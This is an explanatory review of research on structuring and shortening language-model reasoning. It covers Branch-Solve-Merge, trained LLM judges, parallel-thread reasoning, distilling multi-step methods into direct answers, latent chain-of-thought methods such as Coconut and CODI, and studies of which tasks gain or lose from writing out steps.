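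The method also can't supply knowledge that the judge lacks. On reasoning questions, LLaMA-2's agreement rose by ten points when it was given GPT-4's answers. Without them, agreement rose only from 0.46 to 0.48 in a test on 100 comparisons.

### Stories with ten required words

The second task was to write a short, coherent story that includes ten given concepts. The branch module proposes a topic and divides the concepts into two groups, the solve module writes a story for each group, and the merge module combines the two stories. The prompt fixes the number of groups, k, at two, so the model chooses only how to divide the concepts. This takes four calls in total.

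| Method (LLaMA-2-70B-chat) | Stories with all ten concepts (%) | Concepts missing on average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 22 | 27.2 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 21 | 26.6 |
| Self-consistency | 24 | 20.1 |
| Branch-Solve-Merge | 28 | 14.7 |

The "12%" improvement in the abstract is the drop in missing concepts from 27.2% to 14.7%, or 12.5 percentage points. The share of complete stories rose by only six points, which could easily be chance with 100 stories. Stories can't be put to a majority vote, so for the self-consistency baseline the model wrote several and chose the one that seemed to include the most concepts. This achieved more than half of Branch-Solve-Merge's reduction in missing concepts. A program that counted the words would probably have chosen better than the model, making it a stronger baseline.

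Of the 72 incomplete stories from Branch-Solve-Merge, 60 were already missing a concept after the model wrote the two parts, and 12 lost one only in the merge. The merge is less reliable than that count of 12 may suggest, because only 40 pairs of part-stories reached it with every concept in place. It dropped at least one concept from 30% of those pairs.

For overall quality, GPT-4 preferred the Branch-Solve-Merge story to the direct one 93% of the time. The test ran each comparison in both orders and counted a preference only if the two verdicts agreed, so the order of the stories is unlikely to explain the result. Length might explain it, since a story merged from two others could well be longer. In the MT-Bench writing comparisons where people preferred the shorter response, GPT-4 did not agree with them 39% of the time.

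A bias of that size would explain only a small part of the 93%. Suppose the new story was always longer, and GPT-4 chose it whenever people would have and in 39% of the other cases. People would then have to prefer the new story about 89% of the time, since 0.89 + 0.11 × 0.39 is about 0.93. The bias could be larger for stories than for chatbot responses, though, and no human ratings of the stories are available to check this. GPT-4 also compared the new stories only with direct ones, so the 93% doesn't show an advantage over choosing the best of several attempts.

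### When separate parts work

The method suits tasks whose parts depend little on each other. A judge can score clarity without the score for relevance, and the model can write two stories on a shared topic from different sets of words. In the candy problem, by contrast, the model has to work out that Mary had 15 pieces before it can add 10. Solve calls can't build on each other's results in this way, because each runs without the others' output.

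Overlapping criteria cause a different problem, because the merging program counts the same quality more than once. Suppose the model evaluates two computer programs on correctness, efficiency, readability, completeness and user experience. Program A gives the wrong result and gets 1 for correctness, but it looks polished and gets 5 on everything else. Program B works and gets 5 for correctness and 4 on everything else. Both total 21, so they tie even though only B works. A model could give correctness more weight when merging, but it could also make mistakes. The branch module doesn't see the responses, so it can't add a criterion for an unexpected fault in one of them.

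Yang and colleagues list similar weaknesses in their survey. A model may leave out a necessary sub-task or add an irrelevant one, and parallel paths may reach conclusions that conflict. *Second Thought* (2026) also points out that the system still has to wait for the slowest branch.

Two other methods from 2023 are closely related to Branch-Solve-Merge. Skeleton-of-Thought has the model write an outline and then expand its points in parallel, mainly to produce a long answer faster. The points usually remain separate in the finished answer, so the method doesn't need a merge step to reconcile them. Graph of Thoughts is a more general framework in which a program can split, combine, revise or abandon pieces of work. Saha and colleagues describe Branch-Solve-Merge as a special case of it, with a fixed path from branching to merging and no way to go back and revise a bad list of criteria.

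### Judges trained to plan

Later work moved the planning into the judge's own chain of thought. In *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a judge called EvalPlanner. It writes a plan based on the user's instruction alone, applies the plan to the two responses and then gives a verdict. The plan can take any form and may include criteria, a reference answer or tests for a program.

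The team built the training examples without human votes. To create a pair in which one response was known to be better, they had a model alter an instruction and answer the altered version. That answer served as the worse response to the original instruction. For math problems, the worse response was one with a wrong final answer. The model being trained then wrote five plans for each instruction and eight evaluations per plan, four with the responses in each order. Evaluations that picked the better response became positive examples, and the rest became negative examples. The team first fine-tuned the model on positive examples, then used direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred of two outputs more likely relative to the other.

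EvalPlanner scored 93.9 on RewardBench, which tests whether judges pick the better of two responses. The Llama 3.1 70B model it started from scored 84.0. A smaller experiment with 2,500 math instructions shows how training and planning contributed.

| Judge | RewardBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, untrained as a judge | 84.0 |
| Trained to give only a verdict | 86.2 |
| Trained on plans and evaluations | 86.8 |
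| The same, with preference optimization | 90.5 |

Writing a plan and an evaluation added just 0.6 points over a judge trained to give its verdict directly. The larger gain came from preference optimization, which taught the model which plans and evaluations tended to lead to correct verdicts.

EvalPlanner's score also depended on the form of the plan. Free-form plans scored 86.8, plans that listed questions to verify scored 84.8, and plans limited to a list of criteria scored 83.9, about the same as the untrained model. The branch module of Branch-Solve-Merge also produces a list of criteria, so this result counts against that kind of plan. But it doesn't test Branch-Solve-Merge directly, because EvalPlanner works through the plan in one chain rather than in separate calls.

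One of EvalPlanner's examples shows how a mistake in the plan can carry over to the evaluation. The task was to extract a restaurant's name and type from a sentence about a French pub. The plan included a model answer that gave the type as "French pub", and the judge then faulted both responses for writing only "pub". The mistake did no harm here because it affected both responses equally, and the judge correctly chose the one that left out unrequested details.

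*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the same training data but replaced preference optimization with reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts. On PPE, a benchmark with more than 20,000 comparisons, its 70-billion-parameter judge scored 69.6%, against 67.9% for EvalPlanner and 65.8% for Llama 3.3 70B without training as a judge. On JudgeBench, a harder test that requires the right verdict in both orders, J1 scored 60.0%, EvalPlanner 56.6% and Llama 48.6%. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general reasoning model that was also not trained as a judge, scored 68.9% on JudgeBench.

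Whitehouse and colleagues also tried a prompt that tells the model to plan first and then carry out the plan. On three of six test sets, the 8-billion-parameter judge scored higher with this prompt than with a plain instruction to think. It scored lower on the other three, and no difference exceeded 2.3 points. With the plain prompt, the judge learned to write criteria and reference answers anyway, so explicit planning instructions made little difference once training rewarded correct verdicts.

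Position bias remains a problem for these judges. The 70-billion-parameter judge changed about 21% of its verdicts on JudgeBench when the responses swapped places. Rewarding the smaller judge only when its verdict was right in both orders reduced such changes from 36.8% to 28.7% on part of PPE. Scoring each response in a separate call avoids any effect of order but can produce ties, which occurred in 16.6% of JudgeBench comparisons at 70 billion parameters. By the strict standard, the 70-billion-parameter judges got 60.0% right whether they compared responses together or scored them separately.

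### Models that learn to branch

In Branch-Solve-Merge, an external program controls when to split the task. *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models* (Pan, Li et al., 2025) trains a model to do this itself. While reasoning, the model can write a "spawn" command to start several child threads, each with its own instructions. When a child finishes, it returns a short message with a "join" command, and the parent thread continues from these messages without reading the children's full reasoning.

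The task was Countdown, in which the model combines four numbers to reach a target, much like the Game of 24. With a limit of 4,096 tokens per thread, the branching model solved 83.4% of puzzles and a model that searched in a single thread solved 60.0%. This comparison favors branching because each child thread gets its own token limit. With about 20,000 tokens in total for each system, the branching model still led, 80.1% to 66.6%. The results may not carry over to general-purpose models, because these models had only 228 million parameters and the team trained them from scratch on examples from a puzzle-solving program.

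In *ThreadWeaver*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, an ordinary reasoning model, to work on parts of a problem in parallel. They first trained it on 959 of its own chains of thought, in which GPT-5 had marked the passages that could run in parallel, and then used reinforcement learning. The trained model outlines independent sub-tasks, works on them in parallel and then resumes its main chain. Its average accuracy on six math benchmarks was 71.9%, against 72.2% for the original model, but it was 1.14 times as fast on the 2024 AIME competition problems and 1.53 times as fast on Minerva Math. These speedups count only tokens on the longest path, because parallel threads overlap in time.

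These speedups are modest, perhaps because hard problems don't divide neatly into sub-tasks. In *Parason*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish sub-tasks, which must all be done to reach the answer, from trials, which are alternative attempts when the model doesn't know what will work. They labeled the steps that could run in parallel in models' reasoning on 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Trials made up 65.5% of these steps for DeepSeek-V4 and 76.1% for GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 figure is less certain because OpenAI hides the model's full reasoning, so the team had to use summaries. By this measure, sub-tasks of the kind Branch-Solve-Merge creates are a minority of the steps that could run in parallel.

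The team then trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Parason, to do both. It averaged up to 84.7% on four math benchmarks, compared with 81.0% for ThreadWeaver. The paper also reports an acceleration of about 1.7 times, calculated by dividing the total number of tokens written by the number on the longest path. This ratio rises when the model writes extra branches, even if the user waits no less. On three of the benchmarks, a version of Parason with a ratio of 1.71 had a longest path of 15,700 tokens, while ThreadWeaver had a ratio of 1.18 and a longest path of 13,300. Parason's extra branches therefore seem to have improved accuracy without making the wait shorter than ThreadWeaver's.

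Parallel attempts help only if they differ. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity*, examined 1,156 places where a trained model had split its reasoning. GPT-5-mini rated 61.8% of the pairs of paths at least 0.9 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Qian and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which depends only on the final answer. If one approach usually works, training favors repeating it in every path. They added a reward for paths that start with different words, and accuracy improved over earlier parallel methods. They acknowledge that this reward is a rough measure of how much paths differ, because two paths can start with different words and still use the same approach.

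*OPE* (2026) addresses the same problem by giving each path its own outline, which helped most on the hardest problems. Branch-Solve-Merge already guards against the problem in a simple way by giving each solve call a different criterion or group of words.

### A lead agent and its helpers

Since 2025, companies have used a similar structure for long research tasks. Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system* describes a lead agent that plans the work and starts several subagents, which search for information in parallel. An agent here is a language model that uses tools, such as a search engine, over many steps. According to Anthropic, as quoted by the developer Simon Willison, this helps because each subagent has its own context window (the text it can take into account at once) and passes only the most important findings to the lead agent.

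With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal research test. One task was to list every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 stock index. This task is close to ideal for splitting because each company's board can be looked up independently. The single agent ran its searches one after another and failed to find the answer.

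The comparison did not control for computation. Constellation Research, an analyst firm, reports Anthropic's estimates that agents use about 4 times as many tokens as ordinary chats and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, which would mean that multi-agent systems use nearly four times as many tokens as single agents. Anthropic itself says that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. In Tran and Kiela's tests, single agents mostly matched or beat teams that had the same limit on reasoning, which suggests that much of the advantage could disappear under an equal limit. But their questions required combining a few facts, while a search through dozens of companies may not fit in one agent's context window.

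Delegation works less well when the parts of a task depend closely on each other. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* gives coding as an example. If one subagent changes what a function returns while another writes code that relies on the old behavior, both parts may look correct but fail when the lead agent combines them.

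## Training a model to skip the extra steps

Branch-Solve-Merge needs about a dozen calls for each verdict, and even a short chain of thought delays the answer. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can learn from the answers such methods produce and then skip generating the extra text. They tested four methods on one model, LLaMA-2-70B-chat. Jason Weston, one of the team, had also worked on System 2 Attention and Branch-Solve-Merge.

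### Turning slow answers into training data

Distillation usually means training a model on the outputs of another, larger one. Yu and colleagues used one model throughout: it wrote the training answers with a slow method and then learned to give them directly. The procedure needs only questions, without known answers, and has four steps:

1. Run the slow method on each question x to get intermediate tokens z and an answer y.
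2. Keep the answer only if the method gives it consistently.
3. Discard z.
4. Fine-tune the model on the remaining pairs of x and y.

For questions with short answers, the team checked consistency by sampling several answers to each question and keeping the majority answer. They dropped questions with no majority. When the task was to judge two responses, they ran the method with the responses in both orders and dropped the pair if the winner changed. This filter raises the share of right answers in the training data, but any given answer can still be wrong because a method can make the same mistake consistently.

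### Rephrase and Respond

Yu and colleagues also used a fourth method, *Rephrase and Respond* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which makes questions clearer. Deng, Zhang and colleagues had noticed that GPT-4 misread some simple questions. When asked whether Mother Teresa was born in an even month, the model sometimes took "even month" to mean a month with an even number of days. They prompt the model to rephrase and expand the question and then answer it in a single call. In a two-call version, the second call receives both the original and rephrased questions.

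With the one-call prompt, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 52.1% to 99.1% at joining the last letters of two names, from 74.6% to 99.1% on coin-flip questions, and from 65.0% to 89.8% on average over ten tasks. Some of this gain may come from the model writing out steps, since the prompt asks it to expand on the question. Weaker models gained less. Vicuna-13B got 5.5% of the two-name problems right with its own rephrasings and 10.5% with GPT-4's, so unclear wording can't have been its main difficulty.

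The table shows the results of distilling all four methods. The token counts include everything the model wrote, and the judging scores measure agreement with human votes.

| Task | Slow method | Direct (%) | Slow method (%) | Distilled (%) | Tokens (direct / slow / distilled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last letters | Rephrase and Respond, two calls | 30.0 | 44.5 | 98.0 | 27 / 42 / 26 |
| Coin flips | Rephrase and Respond, two calls | 56.1 | 77.2 | 75.7 | 62 / 112 / 50 |
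| Trivia with a user's opinion | System 2 Attention | 51.6 | 76.0 | 81.3 | 165 / 147 / 56 |
| Judging, Open Assistant | Branch-Solve-Merge | 32.0 | 49.1 | 58.4 | 4 / 2,118 / 4 |
| Judging, MT-Bench | Branch-Solve-Merge | 28.1 | 64.5 | 72.4 | 4 / 2,063 / 4 |
| GSM8K | Chain of thought, no exemplars | 7.6 | 52.8 | 7.1 | 57 / 270 / 18 |

On the last-letter task, a method that was right 44.5% of the time produced a distilled model that was right 98.0% of the time. Filtering the training answers by majority vote explains some of this gain. The team sampled eight answers per question, and a wrong letter pair rarely wins a majority because the errors are spread over many possible pairs. But the distilled model still reached 87.5% when it was trained without the filter. More than half of its training answers were wrong in that case, if they were about as accurate as the method was on the test.

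The training set had at most 200 examples, and training took only three steps (updates of the model's parameters). That is very little for learning a new skill. More likely, LLaMA-2 could already join letters, and training mostly taught it what the question wanted. A control supports this reading. The team also fine-tuned the model on its own direct answers, filtered in the same way, and accuracy rose from 30.0% to 69.5%. More than half of the 68-point gain therefore came without any rephrasing. The other 28.5 points came from using the slow method's answers instead. (The rephrasing prompt for this task also told the model to separate the two words, so the experimenters had supplied a hint.)

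On the coin-flip task, by contrast, fine-tuning on filtered direct answers gave 54.5%, slightly below the 56.1% of the model before fine-tuning, so the better training answers mattered. But much of the difficulty seems to have come from the question's wording. Adding "Flip means reverse." to the question raised direct accuracy to 66.8%, about half of the gain from the two-call method, with no extra call or training. Deng and colleagues had already included this sentence in GPT-4's coin questions, so their 74.6% baseline already reflected it.

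But clarifications don't always help. Accuracy fell to 52.9% when Yu and colleagues also added "Answer the Yes or No question." The distilled model was steadier, scoring between 74.5% and 78.9% with all three wordings.

These two models learned to answer without rephrasing the question, but they may still have written out some of their working. Yu and colleagues removed the rephrased question from the training examples, but the final response could still contain an explanation. A coin question needs only "yes" or "no", yet the distilled model wrote 50 tokens on average, which is enough to go through the flips one by one. The 26 tokens on the last-letter task are also enough to name each letter before joining them.

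### Ignoring opinions without deleting them

System 2 Attention rewrites a question to remove the user's opinion before answering it. To distill the method into a model that skips the rewriting, researchers ran it on 6,668 trivia questions, sampled 20 answers to each, and had the model compose a final answer that agreed with the majority. On 350 test questions with an opinion attached, the distilled model got 81.3% right, compared with 76.0% for the full method.

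This result is surprising because the method is based on removing text, yet the distilled model still has the user's guess in its prompt. Weston and Sukhbaatar's method had worked less well when the original prompt stayed next to the rewritten one. After training, the model could apparently disregard the guess. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks who Christopher Robin's father was and suggests Roald Dahl. Before distillation, the model correctly named A. A. Milne but added several sentences about Milne's and Dahl's books, while the distilled model answered in a single sentence.

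The team did not report a control for this task, so some of the gain may come from training on trivia answers of any kind. The distilled model also scored higher on questions without an opinion (78.6%, up from 73.8% before training), but there were only 50 of those, too few to be conclusive.

### A judge that answers in four tokens

The distilled judge is the most convincing case because its four-token output has no room for a written evaluation. The team ran Branch-Solve-Merge on 19,672 pairs of responses from Open Assistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The trained model agreed with people more often than the full procedure did, with about 1/500 as many tokens. It also did so on MT-Bench, which was not in its training data. Its agreement with people on MT-Bench was higher than that of GPT-4's direct verdicts (68.1%) but lower than that of GPT-4 with a chain of thought (73.8%).

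The filter is probably why the trained model did better than Branch-Solve-Merge, the method that produced its training data. It removed every pair on which Branch-Solve-Merge's verdict changed with the order of the responses, so the model learned only from verdicts that did not depend on order. Its position bias on MT-Bench was 9.1%, compared with 21.1% for the full procedure and 80.9% for direct verdicts from the model before this training.

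Yu and colleagues also trained a version that writes a combined evaluation before its verdict. Averaged over MT-Bench's eight categories, this version agreed with people 69.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% for the version that gives only a verdict, so writing out the evaluation did not help this trained judge.

A control judge, trained on filtered direct verdicts, averaged 60.7% agreement, so using verdicts from Branch-Solve-Merge instead added about 11 points. It is harder to tell how much the rest of the training contributed, because the paper reports two very different scores for the untrained model when it gives direct verdicts. Its overall agreement is 28.1%, but its scores by category average 58.4%, close to its overall result with a chain of thought. Training on direct verdicts produced almost three-quarters of the total gain if the starting score is 28.1%, but about a sixth if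 it is 58.4%.

### Why arithmetic word problems resisted

Distillation failed on GSM8K. The team took the majority answer from ten chains of thought for each of 7,461 training problems and fine-tuned the model on those answers alone. The distilled model solved 7.1% of the test problems. Before fine-tuning, the model had solved 7.6% when prompted with eight exemplars that gave only answers, and 52.8% when it wrote out its steps. Taking a majority vote over ten answers raised the distilled model's score only to 7.4%.

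The size of the training set may matter more than its wrong answers. Only 56.8% of the training answers were correct, but wrong answers did little harm on the last-letter task, and Cobbe and colleagues' smaller GPT-3 model had solved just 5.2% of GSM8K after training on correct answers without steps. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) trained Mistral 7B, a model a tenth the size of LLaMA-2-70B, on the answers to 378,000 GSM8K-style problems. It solved 38% of the test problems without steps and 68% with them, so more data doesn't remove the need for steps.

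The tasks also differ in what the model has to learn. "Ignore the user's guess" and "join the last letters" are rules that stay the same for every question, so fine-tuning can store them in the parameters. Each word problem has its own intermediate numbers, such as the 15 pieces in the candy problem, and a model that writes only the answer must compute them in a single pass through its layers. Yu and colleagues said only that GSM8K needs a very different kind of reasoning, and did not settle when distillation works.

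When distillation succeeds, the model can answer without writing out the steps, but the steps may still have been essential for producing good training answers. Each of the judge's training verdicts took thousands of tokens to produce, and direct verdicts, which took fewer, made worse training data. Results on multiplication give stronger evidence that the steps can be essential for this purpose.

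### Removing a chain one token at a time

Two papers led by Yuntian Deng (not the Deng of *Rephrase and Respond*) kept the steps in training and removed them only from the output. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) first trained a teacher model to write out its steps, and recorded its hidden states (the vectors each layer computes at each token) as it wrote. They then trained a student model to answer using a selection of these vectors instead of the written steps, and an emulator to predict the same vectors from the question alone. Finally, they gave the student the emulator's predictions and trained the two together.

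With this method, GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, solved 96% of multiplications of two five-digit numbers, compared with 2% after ordinary training on the answers. GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, solved 97% with four-digit numbers but only 10% with five-digit ones, which suggests that a model needs enough layers to carry out the hidden steps.

Deng, Choi and Shieber's 2024 method, Stepwise Internalization, is simpler. It starts with a model trained to write every step and removes the steps gradually. For 12 × 34, the model first learns to write the partial products, 48 and 360, before the answer. (It writes the digits in reverse order, which makes the sums easier to produce.) The next stage of training leaves out the first token of this working, and each later stage leaves out another, until the model writes 408 immediately after the question.

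GPT-2 Small learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy this way. Writing out the calculation takes 246 tokens, and skipping it made the model 11 times faster. A model trained on the same 808,000 problems with only their answers got none right. Neither model writes any steps when tested, so the difference has to come from the steps the first model saw in training.

Training was fragile, though. Removing 16 tokens per pass through the data instead of 8 made training fail, and of two runs that differed only in their random seed, just one learned the task. With eleven-digit numbers, the model couldn't internalize the whole chain, but when it kept part of the chain, it stayed above 70% accuracy at four times the speed.

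Multiplication always follows the same procedure, which is favorable to this approach. Gains on GSM8K were smaller and less even.

| Method | Model | Answer-only training (%) | Steps internalized (%) | Steps written out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulated hidden states | GPT-2 Medium | 17 | 22 | 44 |
| Stepwise Internalization | GPT-2 Small | 13 | 30 | 41 |
| Stepwise Internalization | Phi-3 3.8B | 28 | 31 | 74 |
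| Stepwise Internalization | Mistral 7B | 38 | 51 | 68 |
| Stepwise Internalization | Llama 3.2 1B | 30.9 | 19.0 | 61.6 |
| Coconut | GPT-2 Small | 19.1 | 34.1 | 44.1 |
| CODI | GPT-2 Small | 19.1 | 43.7 | 44.1 |
| CODI | Llama 3.2 1B | 30.9 | 55.6 | 61.6 |

The last four rows come from *CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which took the Coconut score from the Coconut paper. In *CODI*'s test, Llama 3.2 1B scored lower after Stepwise Internalization than after training without any steps.

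### Vectors in place of words

Coconut and CODI keep the extra passes through the network but replace the words with vectors. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. It feeds the model's top-layer vector back in as the next input without first turning it into a token. A vector can carry much more information than a token.

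Like Stepwise Internalization, Coconut removes the written steps in stages, but it replaces them with vectors. Training scores the model only on the text that follows, so the vectors don't have to reproduce the missing words and can take any form that helps predict that text.

On GSM8K, Coconut scored ten points lower than written steps. It outperformed them on ProsQA, an artificial test in which the model reads a list of statements linking made-up concepts and must find a chain connecting two of them. GPT-2 trained to write its steps often invented links or ended at the wrong concept. With Coconut, its accuracy rose as vectors replaced more of the steps. Hao and colleagues think one vector can represent several possible next steps at once, while a written chain can follow only one. ProsQA was built to require this kind of search, so the advantage may not extend to ordinary problems.

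CODI trains one model on two tasks at the same time. As a teacher, the model learns to write the steps and the answer. As a student, it produces six vectors and then the answer. An extra penalty pulls the two together at the token just before the answer, such as the colon in "The answer is:":

L = (1/M) Σ_l |h_teacher,l − h_student,l|

Here M is the number of layers and h is the hidden state at layer l. The written steps affect the answer through these hidden states, so a student whose hidden states match the teacher's should answer as if it had written the steps. Shen and colleagues left the last step out of the teacher's chain, because the teacher could otherwise copy the result from it.

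On GPT-2 Small, CODI almost exactly matched the accuracy of written steps, and it was 2.7 times as fast as a chain of bare equations and 5.9 times as fast as a chain of full sentences. On Llama 3.2 1B, its accuracy was six points lower than that of written steps. The claim that CODI matches written chains of thought therefore holds only for the smaller model, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

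Much of the later work also uses small models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examines Coconut and CODI on GPT-2, a 1-billion-parameter Llama and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. The results may not carry over to models hundreds of times larger.

Researchers also disagree about whether the model uses the vectors as a scratchpad. The multiplication results show that training with steps can improve a model that has no scratchpad when it answers, so such training could also explain a gain from Coconut or CODI. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) argues for this explanation in chess, crediting the trained weights over the vectors. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) warns against inferring how Coconut and CODI work from visible patterns in their vectors. A stronger test is to change a vector and see whether the answer changes predictably, as *Unlocking the Black Box of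 Latent Reasoning* (2026) does.

The uncertainty matters more because people can no longer read the steps. In the 2023 emulator experiments, the predicted vectors at first corresponded to words resembling the teacher's steps. They no longer corresponded to anything interpretable after the final round of training, which more than doubled accuracy on GSM8K.

Some newer methods replace only part of the process. *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs* (2026) uses a few vector steps to shorten the written reasoning that follows. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) uses discrete tokens instead and suggests that they can give the same savings as vectors.

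In *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2026) instead tried to reduce the computation in each step. Scoring every token in a large vocabulary takes a lot of computation, so during reasoning they replaced this with a small network that produces the next input vector directly. On models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, this improved pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right, for every k they tried. But pass@32, for example, counts a problem as solved even if 31 attempts are wrong, so for k above 1 a user would still need a way to identify the right one.

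## Which tasks gain from a chain of thought, and which lose

Distillation removed the need for written steps when a model judged responses, but not when it solved word problems. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answering across a wider range of tasks. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) looked for tasks on which writing out steps makes models perform worse.

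### A hundred papers and fourteen models

Sprague and colleagues started with all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences on machine learning and language processing. They kept the papers that tested both kinds of prompt on the same model and dataset, which left 110 papers with 1,218 comparisons. When a paper tested several versions of a prompt, they used the best one of each kind. They left out methods that make several calls to the model or use outside tools.

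Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on math and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks together, average accuracy was 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without. Sprague and colleagues did not count this 0.7-point difference as a success, because a chain of thought uses more computation and a fair comparison would give the baseline the same amount.

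Published results can overrepresent tasks on which a method worked, so the team's own experiments are better evidence. They tested 14 models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 20 datasets without examples in the prompt. For each model and dataset, they adapted the program that extracts the answers, which limits the formatting effects that had distorted some results in 2022. In the table, "soft reasoning" means questions in ordinary language that take more than a simple inference.

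| Type of task | Example | Direct (%) | With steps (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | GSM8K | 22.6 | 50.2 | 27.6 |
| Symbolic | deductions from stated rules | 45.2 | 56.1 | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | MMLU | 73.3 | 77.5 | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | short murder mysteries | 58.3 | 60.3 | 2.0 |
| Commonsense | CommonsenseQA | 74.8 | 75.7 | 0.9 |

GPQA, a set of hard science questions included in the math category, lowers that category's average gain. All 14 models scored between 18% and 28% on it with or without a chain of thought, about the same as guessing. Without GPQA, the average gain on math is about 37 points.

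The gain on soft reasoning is small overall but varies widely between models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each gained about eight points, while Qwen 2 7B lost five. On the murder mysteries, GPT-4o's score rose from 70.8% to 87.6%. Across the knowledge, soft reasoning and commonsense datasets, 59 of 182 comparisons showed a statistically significant gain, but 26 of those gains were on MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro, which contain many math questions.

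Testing without exemplars can also hide a gain from a chain of thought. In one dataset, each problem describes several people, and the model must divide them between jobs. Without exemplars, asking for steps lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy from 55.2% to 48.8%. With one worked exemplar, it raised accuracy from 54.4% to 90.0%. On the other datasets, exemplars hardly changed whether steps helped. Sprague and colleagues treat the job-assignment dataset as an exception because its last step is complicated and the exemplar makes it clear.

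### The equals sign

Sprague and colleagues split the MMLU questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response, to find out which questions accounted for the gain. For GPT-4o, about a tenth of the questions fell in the equals-sign group. Chain of thought raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy by 4.2 points, and 2.4 of those points came from that group. Accuracy rose by about 23 points within the group and by 2 points on the rest.

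Sprague and colleagues report that as much as 95% of the gain comes from questions with an equals sign, but the share varied widely between models. It was 94% for Llama 3.1 70B, whose total gain was only 1.9 points, and 10% for Llama 2 7B. The median of the 14 models was about 62%. The pattern is much clearer on MMLU-Pro, where the median was 89%. GPT-4o gained 17.7 points there, 17.1 of them on questions with an equals sign. Some of these questions come from subjects that don't sound mathematical. Llama 3.1 70B rose from 44.0% to 67.8% on business questions, many of which involve calculations.

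The equals sign is less useful for deciding in advance whether to ask for steps, because it often appears only in the model's response.

### Planning and execution

Sprague and colleagues divide solving a math or logic problem into planning, which turns the text into formal steps, and execution, which carries them out. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney says there were 48 people, but Kelly says Courtney overstated the number by 20%. Planning produces the expression 48 ÷ 1.2, which execution evaluates to get 40.

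To separate the stages, the team had models first write a formal plan, either a Python program or a set of logical formulas. In one version the model then answered immediately, in another it worked through the plan in written steps, and in a third an external solver ran the plan (a Python interpreter for math, an automated theorem prover for logic). The results below are for GPT-4o mini. GSM8K-Hard replaces the numbers in GSM8K with larger ones, and ContextHub and FOLIO are sets of logic problems.

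| Method | GSM8K (%) | GSM8K-Hard (%) | ContextHub, simple deductions (%) | FOLIO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 32.8 | 12.3 | 44.3 | 64.0 |
| Plan, then direct answer | 39.3 | 17.4 | 56.2 | 63.5 |
| Plan, then written steps | 92.0 | 51.5 | 63.2 | 70.4 |
| Ordinary chain of thought | 94.2 | 52.2 | 59.2 | 70.4 |
| Plan, then external solver | 90.5 | 70.4 | 90.7 | 62.6 |

On GSM8K, writing a plan as a program before answering directly added only 6.5 points, and working through the plan in steps added another 52.7. The steps therefore help mostly with execution. This also suggests that extra computation isn't the main cause of the gain, since writing the program took extra computation but helped little. On ContextHub, the plan alone added 11.9 points and the written steps only 7.0 more, so execution matters less there.

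Sprague and colleagues call chain of thought a "poor (but universal) approximation" to a solver. The solver was far ahead on GSM8K-Hard and ContextHub, but slightly behind an ordinary chain of thought on GSM8K for three of the four models tested. On FOLIO it couldn't run 25% of GPT-4o mini's plans because they contained errors, and the team scored those as random guesses. A solver thus pays off when execution is hard and the model can write the problem in a form the solver accepts. (Larger numbers don't change the plan, so the solver's drop from 90.5% to 70.4% between the two GSM8K sets must have another cause, perhaps problems that stop making sense with very large numbers.)

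A model also has to use the tool. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which an agent with thinking on worked through a calculation in its own text and got it wrong, but with thinking off sent it to a code tool and got it right.

### Tasks on which thinking hurts people

Nobody can test every task, so Liu and colleagues used psychology to choose which ones to test. In some experiments, people do worse when they put their reasoning into words. The team expected a chain of thought to make models do worse on similar tasks, but only where the limitation that affects people also applies to models. They chose six tasks and predicted that a chain of thought would hurt performance on three.

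In the first task, the model sees strings of letters that follow a hidden grammar, then judges whether new strings follow it too. People do worse when they try to state the rules, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 23.1 points with a chain of thought. The abstract gives a drop of 36.3 points, but that compares o1-preview with GPT-4o answering directly, so some of it may come from differences between the models. Tree of Thoughts recovered little of the loss in a further test, where GPT-4o got 94.0% right answering directly, 62.5% with a chain of thought and 64.6% with Tree of Thoughts.

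The second task is to find a person's face among five pictures. Words are too coarse to capture the small differences between faces, and all six models scored lower when they wrote steps. Two scored below 20%, the rate expected from guessing, even without writing steps, so their results mean little. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, dropped only three points, from 97.8%.

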